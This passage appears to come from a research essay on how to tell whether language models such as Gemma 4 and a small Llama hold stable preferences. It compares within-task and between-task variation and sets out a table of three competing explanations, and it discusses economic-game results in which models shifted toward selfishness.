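Researchers can check whether a model has a stable preference by comparing how much its estimates vary within a task and between tasks. Gemma 4's estimated risk weight hardly changed with the wording of the portfolio question, so an estimate half as large in an insurance task would suggest that the new context matters. The small Llama's estimate changed so much with the wording that researchers could not tell whether a similar drop came from the new context or the wording.

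| Explanation | Rewording the same task | Changing one feature of the situation at a time | Keeping the preference and refitting the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable preference | Estimates vary about as much as they do between tasks | Shifts follow no repeatable pattern | Predictions remain poor |
| Context-dependent preference | Estimates agree | The same feature causes the same shift in other tasks | Predictions remain poor |
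| Wrong error model | Estimates shift with the answer format | Shifts follow the format rather than the outcomes | Predictions improve, including for new choices |

The last column needs care, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to flexible error models too. Researchers should therefore measure the errors separately, on tasks with a stated goal such as maximizing the two players' joint earnings. A context-dependent preference can also fit any result if every new result counts as a new context, so it is a useful explanation only if the feature that caused one shift predicts another.

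The results from Abels and colleagues count somewhat against the first explanation for the gap, that the models lack stable preferences. All three models became more selfish in all three games, and models without stable preferences would be less likely to shift in the same direction. But they described each game in only one way, so we cannot tell from the data whether the models cared less about a partner than about a passive recipient or responded to some shared feature of the game prompts. Researchers could test this by offering the same division of tokens as a questionnaire item and as a one-round game, with several wordings of each.
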